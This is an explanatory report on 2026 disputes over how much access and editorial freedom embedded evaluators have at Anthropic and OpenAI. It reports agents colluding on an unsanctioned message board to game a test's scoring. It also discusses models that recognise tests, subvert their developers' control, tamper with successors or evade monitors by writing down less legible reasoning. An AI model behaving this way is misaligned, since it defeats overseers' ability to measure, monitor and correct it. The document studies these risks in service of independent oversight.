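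METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers of the November study therefore know more about what is missing than readers of the pilot do, even though the November study omits more of the important evidence.

METR published an unwelcome opinion despite Anthropic's redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A private version of the risk report helped METR reach that view.

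METR's *Updates* list two more projects with single companies in October: another review of Anthropic's risk report and a test of OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company. A second round with all four companies could be under way without any public sign. METR's confidentiality rules would probably keep its staff from confirming such a round, and might also keep them from denying it if there were none.

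## The 2026 dispute over what embedded evaluators may publish

After METR's spring review, Ajeya Cotra wanted assessors to work inside AI companies. By mid-September 2026, the heads of several leading companies had said they would allow this. They also promised evaluators some freedom to publish, which proved harder to put into a contract.

### Six days at OpenAI

The July break-in at Hugging Face was a major reason for those promises. OpenAI asked METR to audit the incident independently, but the investigators had only six days and couldn't query the main model.

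METR's August report still established that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers.

Investigators can often work out from records what agents did, but to find out why, they may need access to the model. For example, they could tell the agents how the scoring works, run the same test again, and see whether the agents still attack. METR couldn't do that, and it had only six days, which left little time to follow up on anything odd. It also depended on OpenAI's staff to explain what it was looking at. Its technical contact was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed less than two months later.

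### The September promises

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control" by the company. OpenAI said within days that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had also promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

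These phrases were ambiguous. A company doesn't give all its employees the same access, so an evaluator with "employee-like access" might see as much as a senior safety researcher or as little as a new salesperson. A right to publish "key findings" might not include the evidence for them.

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed stricter terms in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Daniel Kokotajlo, want evaluators to have access equal to that of a company's "highly privileged employees", including private conversations with relevant staff, with exceptions for customers' data. Evaluators would keep full editorial control. They would accept no payment that depended on their findings and do no other significant business with the company.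 They could also go directly to its board, and the company could not retaliate against them for an unflattering conclusion.

The letter allows redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety, through a "time-limited" process. That seems to limit how long the company may take to ask for cuts, but not how long the cut passages stay secret. The letter does not define intellectual property, so a company could accept this condition and still remove almost any technical detail. Several signatories run or work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including Transluce and METR, so they were partly setting terms for their own future contracts.

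*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which appeared three days later, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would first cover how a company monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned.

OpenAI set out its own terms on 22 September. They consist of four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix what assessors find before they publish it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly give software companies time to repair a flaw, and the same practice makes sense for a jailbreak. It makes less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because attackers can't exploit that and a delay mainly helps the managers.

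Anthropic also chose its first embedded evaluator in September, picking Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic is paying Faculty, and conceded when it announced the choice that such an arrangement should not work this way. The Forum's letter permits a fee as long as it doesn't depend on the findings. The letter's ban on other significant business may be harder for Faculty to meet, since a consultancy of Accenture's size is likely to have other dealings with a leading AI company.

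### Apollo's case for starting during training

Apollo Research, which had already studied scheming with OpenAI, argued at the end of September that outside tests usually come too late. Until recently, evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three things they could miss:

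- Staff may have used earlier versions for a long time, so a misaligned model could already have started a rogue deployment or tampered with its successor.
- Many risks depend on the company's monitors and on how people respond to warnings, which nobody can learn by questioning the model.
- A model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

The Hugging Face break-in is a good example of the first problem, because checking a finished product before release could not have prevented an attack by an unreleased model.

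Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to assess the training run itself. They would look at intermediate checkpoints, the exercises and rewards used in reinforcement learning, the transcripts, and what the developer did when warning signs appeared. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI suggests they might find that, as reinforcement learning progressed, a model increasingly favoured what a grader wanted over what users or OpenAI's leaders had asked for. An evaluator who saw only the last checkpoint might notice that preference but couldn't tell when it began or which rewards had strengthened it.

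The argument for earlier access is convincing, although Apollo stood to gain from it because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But earlier access makes publication more contentious, because a company's training exercises and reward design are some of its most valuable secrets.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising embedded evaluations around specific safety claims, which the developer makes and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims about scheming that a developer should be able to make with confidence. "Subversion" here means a model undermining the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors.

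1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
3. It never tried to do so while staff were using it.
4. Its developers would detect any reasoning about doing so.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose a model attempted subversion three times during internal use. If the monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching each attempt, the chance that it misses all three is under 1%. If it has only a 30% chance of catching each one, the chance that it misses all three is about 34%. "We have never seen an attempt" is therefore good evidence if the company's monitor is strong, but very weak evidence if the monitor is poor. An evaluator who could check only the third claim, by searching the monitor's alerts, would learn little.

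Claims also help with publication, because an evaluator can say that the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or is insufficient, even if the company removes the details. But evaluators may find only the problems they look for. A check of four prepared statements might miss a surprise like the agents' message board, so evaluators also need time to search without a fixed question.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

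On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people from its safety team, allegedly for sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They were Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang was a programme manager.

The three fired researchers denied wrongdoing in a four-page letter on 8 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's report, they addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies. They denied leaking to The Information concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, as well as any misconduct in their dealings with METR. They also wrote that the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

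*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Korbak's and Wang's separate accounts of the reasons OpenAI gave for firing them. Korbak said the company told him, but did not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff didn't remove it when she asked.

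OpenAI responded on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It called the conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, but did not disclose the specific violations or link the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

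An outsider can't tell who is right without knowing what information the three shared and what they were allowed to share. Both sides may be partly right. A company can appoint an employee to talk to an auditor and still forbid them to share certain documents, and the employee can break that rule while honestly trying to answer the auditor's question.

Someone in Korbak's position has to make that judgement constantly. Suppose METR asks why the agents' logs stop at a certain hour, and the answer involves an unannounced training method. The employee can answer and risk dismissal, or send the question to a lawyer and perhaps leave METR misled. If the rules are vague, the employee bears nearly all the risk of answering. A company would protect honest employees by listing the permitted subjects in writing, deciding quickly on everything else and keeping a record of what employees share. These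 measures would also help it prove a real breach.

The law gives limited help to employees who talk to private evaluators, since the special protections in California's SB 53 don't cover those disclosures. The Forum's letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. The letter also asks for candid conversations with staff, which are unlikely if only the evaluators are protected.

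### The October negotiations

On 13 October Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices might take secrets to rivals. One source said the ideas under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

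The fear is reasonable, because the same few organisations work for several competitors. But the remedies have drawbacks. An engineer is less likely to admit that a safety test was rushed if a colleague is taking notes. A ban on working at two companies at once would do less harm if it applied to individuals rather than whole organisations. An organisation-wide ban would prevent METR from repeating its four-company review, and nobody might be able to notice that two companies had the same flaw.

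According to Reuters' sources, the two companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that position. Stan reports that both companies disputed the overall account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms until those firms understand its models. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

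Anthropic's account doesn't fit well with the veto it held over METR's reviews in March and May, since METR was hardly a new firm by then. The terms for METR's November study, however, allowed only redactions. The reason for approving new firms' reports is also only partly convincing. A new firm may well misread a result, but the company could point out the mistake, as METR let companies do in the spring, without being able to block the report.

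### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo Research has the broadest assignment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine the four claims about subversion. In the first stage, they will talk with researchers and get selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. The team will publish one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detection.

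METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access, so its work usefully complements Apollo's fixed claims. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed that METR will test OpenAI's monitoring again.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for problems such as deception and manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and can read raw chains of thought and many old transcripts.

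Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He adds that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent audit.

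| Subject | Promise or minimum condition | Terms with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" (Altman); that of highly privileged employees (the Forum's letter) | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| Talking to staff | Candid, one-on-one conversations (letter) | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not approved in advance |
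| Redaction | Only to protect listed interests (letter) | Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo: confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Control of the report | No editorial control by the company (Amodei); editorial independence (OpenAI) | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
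| Payment | None that depends on the findings (letter) | Transluce takes none; OpenAI pays for computing |
| Saying that something is missing | Openness about access and terms (letter) | Apollo and Transluce may explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

The evaluators have much less access than Altman promised. Transluce writes that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who could read those messages might discover that engineers had been joking for weeks about a broken monitor. The messages also contain personal and customer information, which gives a company some reason not to share them all, but it could let evaluators search the channels used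 by the teams under review.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027. Altman didn't promise a small trial, though one may be a sensible start for a company that has never had outsiders in its training systems. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

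The redaction terms vary more than the announcement suggests. Apollo's agreement rules out cutting a finding simply because it makes OpenAI look bad. Transluce's agreement allows redaction of "other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an evaluator learns inside the company. Transluce's chief executive and two of its other leaders had signed the Forum's letter eight weeks earlier, so they accepted terms weaker than the minimum they had called for. They may have judged that limited access was better than none. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which will show how the terms worked in practice.

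Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined. This rule guards against rumour and protects employees, because an engineer's offhand remark can't appear in a report as the company's position. It also slows Apollo down, and asking for confirmation shows OpenAI which remarks interested Apollo, which may be enough to identify the person who made them.

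The dismissed researchers had warned that OpenAI might use their case to end its work with METR or to give auditors much narrower access. OpenAI didn't end the work. The limits on talking to staff are the sort of restriction they feared, but OpenAI has published nothing connecting those limits to the dismissals, and a company worried about leaks might have adopted them anyway.

### When the evidence is also the trade secret

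Most of these arguments are hard to settle because the same information is often both secret and relevant to safety. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

Suppose a company invents a training method that makes its models much cheaper to improve but also leads them to write down less of their reasoning. An embedded evaluator plants 200 harmless rule violations in the work of an old model and 200 in the work of a new one. The company's monitor catches 180 with the old model and 70 with the new one. The evaluator could publish this result at several levels of detail.

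| Published statement | What the public can do with it | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor is not reliable enough | Ask the company for an explanation | Almost nothing |
| After a change in training, detection fell from 90% to 35% | Judge how serious the problem is | A hint that the change was worth keeping |
| The change makes the model write down less of its reasoning | Check whether other companies' models have the same problem | A direction for research |
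| A full description of the method | Test possible repairs | The method |

The second statement would serve a legislator or a customer well, and a company could not easily call it a trade secret. Outside researchers need at least the third. So the evaluator can usually separate the effect from the method, and a company that asks the evaluator to remove the effect as well is probably protecting its reputation.

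The third statement is the difficult one, because it alone may reveal the idea. If competitors learn that a leading company lets its models reason less legibly and is pleased with the results, they may try the same thing, so the warning could spread the dangerous practice. Something like this may have happened with Astra. The Information's 1 September article covered a secret technique behind the model and the security concerns it had raised, and the dismissed researchers later had to deny being the source of the concerns about monitoring.

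An evaluator could publish the second statement immediately and the third after an agreed delay, perhaps six months, or sooner if another company announced the same technique. During the delay, someone with the power to act would need the full text. Under Transluce's agreement, the unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a safeguard because the committee would know if managers had cut something alarming. But the agreement doesn't give the findings to anyone in government, and the committee might agree with the company about what the public should know.

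The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend than any of the redactions. If Transluce found that an unreleased model regularly deceived its users, its public report would describe only the released models and could seem reassuring. Transluce is allowed to say that OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and an alert reader might infer what was left out. But outsiders can already test released models to some extent, and evaluators went inside largely to study the unreleased ones. If OpenAI wants to keep a future product's abilities secret, it could let Transluce report the behaviour without identifying the model.

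### Who should settle a disputed passage

The company knows best which details a rival could use. But it also has the strongest reason to redact too much, because it suffers if a secret gets out, while the public is harmed by unnecessary redactions. An evaluator is biased toward redacting too little, because a leaked method doesn't hurt it and a dramatic finding may bring it attention and funding. However, it may also want the company to invite it back, which gives it a reason to accept the company's redactions.

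Evaluators also have to persuade people that they are independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about dangerous AI. Shared beliefs may influence which risks an evaluator looks for, though they don't make its findings wrong. The Forum's letter recommends embedding several organisations with different viewpoints and publishing their disagreements, which seems better than looking for an evaluator with no opinions.

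A regulator could demand the original report and penalise a company for hiding a danger. The European AI Office comes closest to this role, since it already receives full Model Reports. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the federal testing centre, whose staff now report informally to the White House, according to PBS News. An administration that wanted to keep American companies ahead, or was in a dispute with one of them, would have its own reasons to release or suppress passages of a report.

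The remaining option is an arbiter whom neither side controls. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed creating an industry standards body even before Amodei's September call, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. A body set up and paid for by the three companies would not be neutral, but it could write the rules for a neutral panel. The company and the evaluator could each choose one member, and those two could choose a third. The panel would read only the disputed passages, so it would learn far fewer secrets than the evaluator had. It would need a short deadline, or a company could delay a warning until after a model's release by contesting every paragraph.

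OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has a partial version of this. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly. The committee, which Transluce calls independent, is part of the foundation's board, so the final decision stays within OpenAI's structure. A separate panel would be an improvement, especially if the evaluator could publish its overall verdict while the panel considered the details. But the panel would hear only the disputes that evaluators chose to bring, and METR challenged relatively few redactions in the spring.
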